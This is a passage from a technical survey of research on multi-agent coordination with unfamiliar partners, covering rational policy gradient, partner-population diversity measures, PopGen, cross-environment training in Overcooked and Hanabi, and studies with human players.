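With rational policy gradient, the manipulators led one base agent to collect red coins and the other green. The cross-play score fell but never reached zero. When agents from different teams met, each first took a coin of its own colour, then responded to the mismatch by picking up a coin of the other colour. An agent that holds one coin of each colour matches its partner half the time. CoMeDi's agents did not adapt this way, and their cross-play score quickly fell to zero.

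Lauffer and colleagues then gave the agents an easy way to do harm by adding a corner square that reduced both agents' reward by 0.1 for every step either of them stood on it. CoMeDi's agents learned to stand there in cross-play, while the rational agents avoided it with every partner.

In a harder version, agents couldn't see their partner's position, which made it difficult to adapt. Lauffer and colleagues attacked trained agents in this version using partners that maximise regret, meaning another agent could do well with those partners but the victim could not.

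| How the victim trained | Score at the end of training | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Against regret-maximising partners with rational policy gradient | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The diversity objective made the agents barely more robust than self-play did. Training directly against difficult but sensible partners improved robustness far more and lowered the training score by only 0.05. This suggests the constraint may be more useful for finding an agent's weaknesses than for collecting different conventions.

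### Larger kitchens and small Hanabi

For Overcooked and Hanabi, Lauffer and colleagues ran each method five times and paired all the agents. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, self-play agents from separate runs scored very low together. Rational policy gradient agents scored much higher and rarely fell close to zero. Partner-play can't explain most of this gain, because eight of the nine other agents each agent could meet came from separate runs. But the rational policy gradient agents had also practised with several changing partners, so they may have done better because they had seen more situations, as in Gessler and colleagues' experiment, rather than because they had learned more conventions.

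In Forced Coordination, the rational agents played almost perfectly with any partner when their role was to receive onions over the counter, wherever the partner put the onions down. The other methods' agents could handle only one way of passing.

The Hanabi tests used smaller versions of the game, with three or four colours and the same number of ranks, instead of five of each. Lauffer and colleagues describe their method's cross-play in these games as comparable to or better than that of the alternatives. The advantage was less clear than in Overcooked, partly because self-play with a larger entropy bonus also did well.

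### Seeds that agree with each other and fail with outsiders

Lauffer and colleagues trained self-play agents with entropy bonuses of weight 0.01 and 0.05. With the larger bonus, separate runs often converged on the same strategy, so the agents scored well in cross-play with each other. They often scored close to zero when paired with agents trained by other methods. In Forced Coordination, even the two groups of self-play agents were completely incompatible with each other, although they differed only in the size of the bonus.

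This is across-run collapse, which the usual cross-play test can't detect, as in the landmark task when every run goes north.

The effect surprised Lauffer and colleagues in Hanabi, where earlier work had found very poor cross-play after self-play. They suggested that the smaller game or their agents' lack of memory might explain it. Forkel and colleagues followed up and found the same effect in the full game, with networks that do have memory.

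| Players | Entropy bonus | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Two | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Three | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| Three | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |

After training, the agents always took their most probable action, which avoided most of the performance loss from the added randomness. Networks without memory needed a much larger bonus before separate runs produced similar strategies. Agents trained with different bonuses also played together almost perfectly, as long as both bonuses were large and close in size.

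Even when every run learns the same strategy, that strategy may not be the best one. Forkel and colleagues describe a game with three options, where matching on either of the first two earns 3 and matching on the third earns 2. A large bonus makes agents value the first two equally and above the third. If each agent then picks between those two at random, they earn 1.5 on average, although they could earn 2 every time by choosing the third.

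How well agreement between seeds predicts coordination with outside partners depends on who those partners are. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether it predicts coordination between agents built by separate teams of engineers using the same method. They made 22 versions of Other-Play for the game Yokai, varying details such as the network and the learning rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded the 11 versions that did poorly in self-play. Among the rest, the average score was 4.89 for agents paired within the same version and 4.85 for agents paired across versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

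Cross-play between seeds can be a fair test if everyone has agreed on the training method, although Wolski and colleagues tried only one method in one game. The agents in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments failed with partners trained by other methods, and playing with such partners is closer to playing with a person.

### Cost and scale

Differentiating through another agent's learning takes a lot of computation. Lauffer and colleagues report that adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play because it trained twice as many agents, and that adding manipulators slowed it by about another factor of three. The estimated gradients are also noisy, so training needs large batches. In the earlier version of the paper, they also report that poor settings could make a manipulator's policy collapse and earn very little reward.

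Rational policy gradient also has to use a simpler policy gradient method than PPO, with one update per batch, because PPO's clipping might interfere with the manipulators' gradients. There is no proof that the base agents become best responses to any partner, since each one only moves towards a best response to a manipulator that keeps changing.

The diversity experiments trained two policies at a time, so a single run could find at most two of the four landmarks. A larger population would need a manipulator for each additional base agent. Lauffer and colleagues tested the base agents themselves instead of using them to train a separate cooperator, and they reported results only with other trained agents as partners.

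## Does a more diverse population coordinate better? Two experiments that disagree

More diverse populations should train better cooperators if they are more likely to include a member that resembles a new partner. Two experiments from 2026 tested this. In one, the most diverse population trained the worst cooperator, but in the other, cooperators improved as their populations included more strategies.

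### A thousand kinds of cook

In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues set out to build the most varied Overcooked population they could. They used quality-diversity search, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites. They sorted behaviours into a grid by the number of onions picked up, plates picked up and ingredients put in the pot. Each count had ten levels, which made 1,000 cells.

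Every team started from the same trained PPO agent, and the search changed only the last layer of its network. The search sampled new weights near those of promising teams and kept any team that filled an empty cell or beat the team already in its cell. It also swapped cooks between stored teams.

The researchers then trained cooperators with memory on this population and on four existing ones, each with 36 policies. They used three seeds and six kitchens, and tested the cooperators with partners from ZSC-Eval, the benchmark whose partners are trained with random event rewards.

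They measured diversity in three ways. Skill variance is the variance of the teams' average returns. Event dispersion measures how widely the teams' counts of subtasks are spread:

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log(\lambda_i+\varepsilon)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the counts along the five directions in which they vary most, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Joint dispersion includes each team's return along with the counts.

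| Population | Skill variance | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion | Loss after partner swap | Return with new partners, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 14.32 | 8.61 | 9.22 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Maximum entropy training | 16.97 | 6.65 | 7.50 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory diversity | 16.24 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 8.20 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
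| Quality-diversity search | 4.77 | 10.34 | 10.72 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The dispersion scores are logarithms, so the gap between 10.34 and 8.61 means that the subtask counts were spread only about 19 per cent more widely in each direction than those of hidden-utility self-play.

Across the five populations, the rank correlation between event dispersion and return is −0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. Between skill variance and return, it is 0.3. Five populations are too few to establish a trend, and both figures depend heavily on the new population. Without it, the correlation is 0.2 for event dispersion and −0.4 for skill variance. The experiment shows that a very diverse population can train a poor cooperator, but not that diversity is generally harmful.

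The new population also differed from the others in ways that have little to do with diversity. All its teams came from one network, and they varied far less in skill, although Strouse and colleagues had found such variation valuable. The teams could all have been good or all poor. Training time may have mattered too. If the cooperator practised with every team in a full archive, it spent only 50,000 of its 50 million training steps with each one, compared with about 1.4 million for each partner in a population of 36.

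### Learning to read a partner

Hedayatian and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that a useful population teaches the cooperator to infer what its partner is like. They relate this to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. To test for it, they changed the cooperator's partner halfway through an episode and measured the loss:

$$\Delta_{ij}=J_{ii}-J_{ij}$$

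Here $J_{ij}$ is the return when training partner $i$ plays the first half and partner $j$ the second. A cooperator that has adapted to partner $i$ will still act as if it were playing with $i$ after the swap and should lose reward, while one that treats all partners alike should lose nothing. Differences in skill between partners cancel out in the average, since every partner appears equally often in each half.

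The cooperator from hidden-utility self-play lost the most when its partner changed, and also did best with new partners. The one from quality-diversity search did slightly better after the change, which suggests that it had learned to play the same way with everyone. Ni and colleagues saw something similar in their signalling game, where a single cooperator settled on a fixed compromise as the pool of senders grew.

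Across the five populations, the swap loss had a correlation of 0.7 with the return from new partners. A random ordering of five populations would produce a correlation at least that high about 12 per cent of the time. The measure also uses raw returns, so a cooperator with low returns can lose only a little in a swap, and a small loss may partly reflect poor coordination. The test requires a trained cooperator, so researchers can't yet use it to choose a population before training the cooperator.

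*JaxAHT* gives more direct evidence that inferring the partner's behaviour can help. It compared ordinary PPO with MeLIBA, which gives the cooperator a learned summary of how its partner behaves. MeLIBA did substantially better in two Overcooked kitchens, whether the partners came from Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi. It brought little or no benefit in a foraging game and did markedly worse in a small version of Hanabi. MeLIBA probably helped in Overcooked because cooks have roles, so a partner who carries onions needs different help from one who serves soup.

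### Strategies described in words

Teiletche and colleagues object that the usual diversity measures can count two cooks as different because they take different routes, even if both only carry onions. Their method, PopGen, therefore starts with descriptions of strategies in ordinary language.

In the first stage, a language model reads a description of the environment and proposes about twice as many behaviours as needed. It also gives a probability for each one, which encourages less typical answers. In a second request, the model combines the proposals into a smaller set of the best.

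To measure how different the descriptions are, the researchers convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With $e_k$ as the embedding of description $k$, scaled to length 1, the diversity of $K$ descriptions is

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<\ell}\sqrt{2\,(1-e_k^\top e_\ell)}$$

This is the average distance between the embeddings of two descriptions. The distance is 0 when the embeddings are the same and about 1.41 when they are at right angles.

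Nonsense can score highly on this measure, so another language model grades each description from 0 to 5 on realism, relevance and specificity, for a maximum of 15. Sets of 30 behaviours from PopGen averaged 0.728 for diversity and 12.74 for quality. Asking for each behaviour separately raised quality to 14.45 but lowered diversity to 0.446. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had already used a language model to invent teammates in *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination*. PopGen's sets were 30 per cent more diverse than those from this earlier method, but scored 6 per cent lower on quality.

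The quality score applies only to the text. In the second stage, PopGen turns each description into a working partner:

1. A language model writes a program that chooses the partner's actions.
2. The program plays several episodes with a fixed scripted teammate, each from a different starting position.
3. A model that reads images and text judges whether each episode matches the description. The share that match is the program's adherence.
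4. If adherence is too low, another language model diagnoses the problem and the first one rewrites the program.

After up to five attempts, the best partner programs matched the descriptions of their intended strategies in about 66 per cent of episodes from new starting positions, up from 57 per cent on the first attempt.

Li and colleagues' method has the language model write a reward function instead and trains a partner to maximise it. When Teiletche and colleagues did this with the same descriptions, adherence was only 43 per cent. Cooperators trained with those partners also earned less in all four test environments. In the foraging game, where adherence differed most, programs matched their descriptions in 61 per cent of episodes and trained partners in about 13 per cent. Writing a program took about 8 seconds, while training a partner took about 48 minutes.

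### Results with scripted partners

The cooperator trained with four PopGen partners, more often with the more difficult ones. The environments were Overcooked, the four-landmark rendezvous, a foraging game in which agents sometimes have to load food together, and a hunting game. In the hunting game, one agent can catch a rabbit for 0.5 points, but catching a stag requires both agents and is worth 2.

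For each environment, the researchers wrote four test partners by hand and did not show their descriptions to the language models. One rendezvous partner always heads for the farthest landmark, and another approaches its teammate and then leaves for a distant landmark. In Overcooked, one partner only fills pots, one fills and starts them, and two fetch plates and serve soup but never handle onions. The table gives each cooperator's return with its worst test partner, followed by the standard deviation over five runs.

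| Cooperator's training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| Maximum entropy training | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Self-play with different seeds | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

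PopGen's advantage is clearest in the hunting game. In the rendezvous task it tied with CoMeDi, whose results varied less. Returns in Overcooked can't be negative, so the standard deviation can be that far above the mean only if at most two of the five runs beat the mean. Most PopGen cooperators therefore scored below the mean of 31.2 with their worst partner.

The average Overcooked returns have a similar problem. PopGen averaged 121 across the four partners, compared with 86 for CoMeDi, but its lead came mainly from games with the partner that fills and starts pots.

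| Overcooked partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills pots and starts them | 341 | 81 | 242 |
| Only fills pots | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Fetches plates and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |

With both serving partners, the cooperator has to bring the onions, and CoMeDi's cooperator earned at least twice as much as PopGen's. But across all four environments, 14 of the 16 test partners did at least as well with PopGen's cooperator as with any other.

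The self-play populations show both kinds of collapse. In the rendezvous task, each set of four policies covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, almost exactly what four random choices would give. Most of the collapse in this task is therefore within runs, with little sign that different runs favour the same landmark. One set covered all four landmarks, yet every self-play cooperator scored 0 with its worst partner. Practising with teams that end at each landmark evidently doesn't prepare an agent for a partner that approaches it first and then walks away.

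In Overcooked, all 20 self-play policies spent at least two thirds of their counted actions fetching onions or putting them in pots. This similarity may reflect unfinished learning rather than across-run collapse. When the policies played with themselves, serving soup made up 0 per cent of each policy's actions, after rounding. Self-play agents in other studies delivered soup regularly, although in different kitchens. PopGen's programs could draw on a written account of the whole task, so some of its advantage may come from having partners that can complete the task.

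### More partners or more distance

To test diversity more closely, Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of distinct PopGen partners in Overcooked from one to eight. Every training pool had eight members, so smaller sets were filled out with copies. With one or two distinct partners, every cooperator scored about 0 with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case return averaged up to 39. Adding the fourth partner raised the average return by 34 per cent, and adding more partners raised it little further.

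Diversity rose from 0 with one distinct partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. Much of that rise comes from having fewer identical pairs in the pool. In a pool with two copies each of four partners, 24 of the 28 pairs are different. If any two different partners are 0.6 apart, which is close to the average for PopGen's Overcooked descriptions, the pool's diversity is 0.51. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of having more distinct partners, but it doesn't test whether partners with more distant descriptions are better than the same number with similar ones.

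The jump at three partners probably comes from the two roles in the test. Half the test partners load the pot and half serve, so the cooperator needs practice with both. A set of one or two training partners can easily miss a role. Once both roles are present, another partner that loads the pot adds little, however unusual its description. This fits the argument in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* that a population should cover the different responses a cooperator may need.

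### Do the results conflict?

The two experiments varied different things, which makes their conclusions easier to reconcile. In PopGen, diversity grew because a small population gained new strategies. Hedayatian and colleagues compared already-large populations produced by different methods. A cooperator could gain a lot from each new partner when it has only a few, but stop gaining by the time it has hundreds.

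They also measure diversity differently. The quality-diversity grid puts a cook who picks up six onions in a different cell from one who picks up seven, although both need the same help. PopGen would probably describe both as onion carriers. But two descriptions can differ in wording or motive and still call for the same response, so distance between texts doesn't guarantee a useful difference either.

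The two methods also define quality differently. Quality-diversity search keeps the team with the highest return in each cell but sets no meaningful minimum, so a cell can hold a bad team if the search finds no good one. PopGen checks that a description is realistic and that the program follows it, but doesn't require a high return. Two cooks who only fill pots would never deliver a soup together, but each is a useful partner for someone who serves.

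The choice of test partners matters just as much. Teiletche and colleagues took care not to reveal the test behaviours to the language models, but their training and test partners are all short programs that each follow a rule one can state in a sentence. One generated partner described in the paper specialises in carrying onions to the pot, which makes it almost identical to the test partner that only fills pots. People rarely stick to one job so rigidly, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need a study with human players.

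Hedayatian and colleagues' test is biased the other way. Hidden-utility self-play did best there, and ZSC-Eval trains its test partners in much the same way, using random rewards for events. In both experiments, the population built most like the test partners won, so neither experiment separates the benefit of diversity from the benefit of resembling those partners.

### Specialists and generalists

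Another possible explanation is that the cooperator needs partners with clear preferences. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, distinguish a population's diversity from the specialisation of its members. In their multi-recipe version of Overcooked, diversity is the entropy of the dishes the whole population makes. Specialisation is the negative of the average entropy of each team's own dishes.

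Suppose four teams can each make any of four dishes. If each team sticks to a different dish, the population has a diversity of $\log 4$, about 1.39, and a specialisation of 0, the highest possible. If every team chooses at random, diversity is still 1.39 but specialisation is −1.39. The cooperator then sees the same variety of meals but has no stable preferences to learn. Adding the two measures gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 1.39 for the first population and 0 for the second. The bonus in maximum entropy training does not distinguish between them.

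Charakorn and colleagues found that training with unspecialised partners produced less robust cooperators, as did training with "overfit" partners, which fail even with an agent that can handle every recipe. Training partners to score badly in cross-play gave diverse specialists, but many of them were overfit. Mixed play reduced the overfitting but could also make the partners less specialised. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* addresses this by training a new partner to earn reward alongside each original one. The new partner keeps the original's preference but loses much of its rigidity.

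PopGen's cooks are specialists almost by definition, whereas many cells in the quality-diversity grid describe cooks who do some of everything. A cooperator gains little from identifying which of these generalists it is playing with. This could explain the low swap loss, but neither experiment measured specialisation.

### How diversity and performance relate elsewhere

Other studies suggest that some diversity helps, but that pushing for more can be useless or harmful. In Hanabi, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* varied the weight on a diversity term. With a weight of 0, the partners soon chose the same actions and the cooperator did worse in cross-play. A weight of 10 made the partners no more diverse than a moderate weight did, but lowered their self-play scores.

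Tisnikar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated a partner's capabilities by comparing its behaviour with several plausible plans. Moderately different plans gave the best estimates. Requiring larger differences left fewer plans for comparison and discarded informative ones.

Differences between agents also have to matter for the task. In a game where two agents must reach the same rewarded position, Rahman and colleagues showed that an earlier method produced a population whose members differed only superficially. A better population included at least one partner heading for each rewarded position.

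*JaxAHT*, the most carefully controlled comparison, found that ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi did best overall, but none led in every task. It gave the methods that generate partners equal amounts of training within each task and tried up to 140 settings for each method. Its test partners included scripted agents, agents trained by several methods and, for some games, models based on human play. It divided returns by the best known result with each partner so that weak partners didn't distort the averages. Fictitious Co-Play has no diversity objective, and its strong results suggest that some earlier comparisons tuned it less carefully than the newer methods.

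Action-based diversity predicts coordination no better. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, CoMeDi's partners had the highest average action-diversity score, 0.429, but the cooperator that did best with people trained with the lowest-scoring population, at 0.299. That cooperator's training method also varied the kitchens, however.

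## Varying the kitchen as well as the partner: trials with human players

The cooperator that did best with people in that comparison had trained in a huge number of generated kitchens. Most earlier methods keep the task fixed and vary the partners. If the task itself changes from game to game, a habit such as always walking clockwise may stop helping, and a diversity objective may be unnecessary.

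### One agent in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this idea by training a single agent in self-play and drawing a new layout $m$ for each episode:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal M}\big[J_m(\pi,\pi)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the range of layouts and $J_m$ is the return in layout $m$. The objective has no partner population and no diversity term.

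The simplest test places two agents on a small grid with two goal squares. The agents earn reward while they occupy different goals. In the fixed version, both goals are equally far from both agents, so the agents may learn in one self-play run that red goes up and blue goes down, and in another run learn the reverse.

When the positions are random, a rule such as "red takes the upper goal" reduces the agents' reward. Leaving out ties, it sends them the longer way in half of the layouts, and they earn nothing from the goals while they walk. A rule based on distance earns more, and agents trained in separate runs can each learn it. Random positions also put the agent in many situations that a fixed routine would never reach. That alone could help the agent play with new partners, as Gessler and colleagues found when they restarted self-play from stored situations.

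Agents trained on random positions scored 0.931 in the fixed layout with partners from other runs, although they had never trained on that layout. An agent that responded perfectly to its partner would have scored 0.955. Without memory, the agents never earned a positive return.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and puts the onions, plates, pots and serving points in new places. It checks that the task is still possible, and sometimes rotates the kitchen. It can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. The standard kitchens never appear in training, but their walls do, so these kitchens are more familiar than completely new ones would be.

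Agents trained in a single kitchen learned almost nothing that transferred. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or efficient end-to-end training (E3T) scored 0. E3T trains an agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random actions, and adds a network that predicts the partner's next action.

In the five standard kitchens, Jha and colleagues found that the cross-environment agent also had better average cross-play than these methods. Kang and colleagues only partly reproduced this result when they used the agent as a baseline for state blocking. The table gives their cross-play returns.

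| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 |

The cross-environment agent, which trained on varied layouts, did better than plain self-play in every kitchen. It did better than Fictitious Co-Play only in Coordination Ring, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. It trained for 100 times as many steps, but not in the test kitchens.

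Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, half to play in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent earned significantly more with them than Fictitious Co-Play did, but less than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. People still preferred the cross-environment agent to E3T, and collided with it least. They also rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that makes way for people and goes along with their plans is pleasant to play with but earns less when those plans are poor.

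### Conventions that work in every layout

Changing the layout removes a convention only if the convention works badly in some layouts. Jha and colleagues tried a version of the goal game with two green squares and two pink ones, where the agents had to occupy both squares of one colour. The cross-play score fell from 0.931 to 0.404 in the fixed layout and from 0.966 to 0.446 in new layouts. Jha and colleagues call the drop in new layouts slight, although it is more than half. The scores probably fell because "always choose green" works wherever the squares are, though it takes a few extra steps when the pink squares are closer. The score was still higher than the 0.251 for a population method trained in the fixed layout.

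*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes the same weakness in a foraging task. Two agents must reach one of two goals and stay there together. The goals move between episodes, but the agents must still agree on one, much as in the four-landmark task. Agents trained by cross-environment cooperation did well at new goal locations with the partner from their own training run. When both the partner and the locations were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the paper's method, which varies both in training.

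Similar conventions appeared among agents that had each trained in self-play on generated kitchen layouts. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some of these agents carried an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise. Carroll and colleagues' agents had collided with people over the same choice. So even training on an enormous range of kitchens doesn't guarantee that every run settles on the same rule for passing in a corridor.

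### Cross-Environment Co-Play

The proposed method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, uses those disagreements as training material:

1. Train agents separately in self-play, each with its own random seed and with a new kitchen in every episode.
2. Save early, middle and late copies of each agent, as in Fictitious Co-Play, and freeze them.
3. Train a cooperator with memory, drawing both a random kitchen and a random frozen partner for each episode.

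The population came from six agents, with two more kept for testing. The cooperator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal M,\ \pi_k\sim\mathcal P}\big[J_m(\pi_C,\pi_k)\big]-\lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of frozen partners. The second term penalises the cooperator for poor predictions of what will happen next:

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t^C)\big]$$

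Here $z_t$ is the network's summary of the episode so far, $a_t^C$ is the cooperator's own action and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. The next state also depends on the partner's action, which the cooperator doesn't know in advance. Suppose everything is certain except whether the partner will step left. If the network gives that step a probability of 0.5 and the partner takes it, the loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The penalty trains the network to keep track of things that help it anticipate the partner, without favouring any particular action in the kitchen.

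In cross-play, the Cross-Environment Co-Play cooperator had a higher average return across the five standard kitchens than self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, maximum entropy training, CoMeDi, cross-environment cooperation and PACE, which rewards a cooperator for identifying its partner. The single-kitchen methods had a separate agent trained for each standard kitchen, while the Cross-Environment Co-Play cooperator had trained in none of them. In 100 further kitchens, the single-kitchen agents failed, and Cross-Environment Co-Play did better than cross-environment cooperation.

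### The study with 73 people

The researchers then recruited 73 people online, aged 19 to 72, and randomly assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. One agent was trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play, and the others with each of the five methods above other than self-play. For each game, the software picked one of the method's eight training runs, so that no method's result depended on a single seed.

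Across the two kitchens, people earned significantly more with Cross-Environment Co-Play than with any of the other five agents. The paper shows the average returns only in charts. After each game, people rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven statements. They rated Cross-Environment Co-Play as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents.

The statistical test for returns treated games with different agents as if different people had played them. People who play well tend to do so with every agent, so this choice probably made real differences harder to detect. A bigger limitation is that the six agents didn't include E3T, which had earned the highest returns with people in these same two kitchens in Jha and colleagues' study, or the generative partner models, which had also done well with people. The study gives good evidence that adding partners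 and prediction improves on varied kitchens alone, but it doesn't establish that the resulting agent is the best available partner for people.

Kang and colleagues included several of the missing methods in their study, in which 40 people played 60-second games. State blocking earned the highest returns in all five standard kitchens, ahead of E3T, cross-environment cooperation and a generative method. It also had the fewest collisions per soup. The method trains agents only in the existing kitchen, where it makes partners avoid certain situations. Changing the task this way can evidently help without a layout generator, although no study has compared state blocking with Cross-Environment Co-Play.

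### What the result says about diversity objectives

Cross-Environment Co-Play uses no diversity objective, and its partners differ only because of their seeds and training time. Its success with people therefore can't be due to a diversity bonus, but the study doesn't show that such a bonus would be useless. The table sorts the main methods by how they vary the kitchen and the partner.

| Training partners | One kitchen | Many kitchens |
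|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | Self-play | Cross-environment cooperation |
| Different seeds and saved copies | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Co-Play |
| Agents trained to differ | Maximum entropy training, CoMeDi | Not tested |

Maximum entropy training and CoMeDi lost to a method that also varied the kitchens. Researchers would still need to train agents with these diversity objectives on varied kitchens to find out whether the objectives still help there.

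The partners' measured diversity doesn't explain the result. In both kitchens used in the human study, the Cross-Environment Co-Play partners had the lowest action-based diversity score of the four populations. They scored 0.245 in Coordination Ring, where the others scored between 0.384 and 0.456, and 0.334 in Counter Circuit. However, the score compares partners in one kitchen at a time. The cooperator met them in many, and two agents that behave alike in one kitchen may differ in another.

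The prediction loss may account for part of the gain. Removing it clearly lowered cross-play scores, and the cross-environment agent in the human study didn't have it. E3T and state blocking also train their agents to predict the partner's actions. When Kang and colleagues removed that prediction from state blocking, the cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 142. Testing an agent with varied kitchens and prediction but no partner population would have helped separate the effect of prediction from that of the partner population.

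Cross-Environment Co-Play also used more training, about seven times as many steps as a single cross-environment agent if its six partners each trained for as long as the cooperator. Jha and colleagues' agents were still improving when training stopped at 3 billion steps, so some of the gap might close with longer training.

More partner variation doesn't always help, though. When Jha and colleagues combined varied kitchens with E3T's partly random partner, the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens dropped from 130.5 to 28.2. They thought the random actions made an already difficult training problem too noisy, and that it might need a larger network and longer training. The frozen partners in Cross-Environment Co-Play are less erratic than E3T's partner, and the network can learn from the prediction loss even when a game earns no reward.

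### Reading a partner's skill

To see what the cooperator had learned about its partners, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's summary $z_t$. It correctly identified the partner as an early, middle or late copy more often than chance, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. The same test failed on the cross-environment agent, which had trained only with itself.

This information also affected how the cooperator played. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion next to a pot that contains one onion, while another pot contains two. With a well-trained partner, it usually puts the onion in the nearer pot and leaves its partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the other pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. The people the classifier put in the "late" group also reported the most experience with Overcooked,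 though the relationship was loose.

This supports Hedayatian and colleagues' suggestion that a useful population teaches a cooperator to work out what its partner is like. But here the cooperator learned mostly about its partner's skill, and the researchers say the network represents broad ability better than a particular partner's intentions. Saved copies had also contributed more than extra seeds in Fictitious Co-Play. Varied skill may therefore matter more to the result than the clockwise and anticlockwise conventions.

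Partners can vary in skill without any saved copies. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, create a new partner by mixing the current agent with random actions:

$$\pi_p=\epsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}}+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi$$

This method draws $\epsilon$ at random between 0 and 1, whereas E3T fixes it in advance. It also makes some random policies favour certain actions, then trains with the partners whose returns vary most from game to game. Returns don't vary if the agent always succeeds or always fails with a partner, so training concentrates on partners with whom it sometimes succeeds.

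In the five standard kitchens, the method averaged 94.4 with unfamiliar test partners, compared with 76.8 for E3T and 67.8 for maximum entropy training. Dropping the selection rule lowered the average only to 90.0, so most of the gain came from the wider range of partners. When paired with people, the method also earned higher returns than its competitors. Its training partners differ from one another, although the method does not reward them for differing.

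A joint version chooses a kitchen and a partner together. Because some kitchens offer higher returns than others, it divides the variance by the square of the average return. If a team earns a fixed reward with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, the new score is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 when the team succeeds half the time and 9 when it succeeds one time in ten. The new score is therefore highest for pairs of kitchen and partner with which the agent almost always fails, while the original score is highest for those with which it succeeds half the time.

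### Generating partners from recorded games

Generative models can also provide a wider range of partners. GAMMA, a method from 2024, trains a variational autoencoder on recorded games played by people or simulated agents. The encoder compresses a game into a short list of numbers, $z$, and the decoder uses $z$ and the game so far to predict a player's next action. After training, sampling a random $z$ produces a new partner, whose strategy may combine or fall between those in the recordings.

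Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, replace the random choice of $z$ with an adversary that looks for partners the cooperator handles badly. It maximises

$$J(\pi_z,\pi_z)-J(\pi_z,\pi_C)$$

where $\pi_z$ is the partner that the decoder produces from $z$. This is self-play return minus cross-play return, the same quantity that taught LIPO's agents to sabotage outsiders. Here the decoder is frozen. The adversary can only choose among the partners it already produces, so it can't teach them a new handshake.

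Subtracting the cooperator's return from the partner's self-play return also stops the adversary from favouring partners that do nothing. A partner that stands in a corner earns 0 both with a copy of itself and with the cooperator, so the difference is 0. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimise only the cooperator's return, it kept choosing partners like that, and the cooperator did worse.

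However, the same rule can exclude useful specialists, such as Teiletche and colleagues' cook that only fills pots. This cook earns nothing when paired with a copy of itself, so its score can't be above 0.

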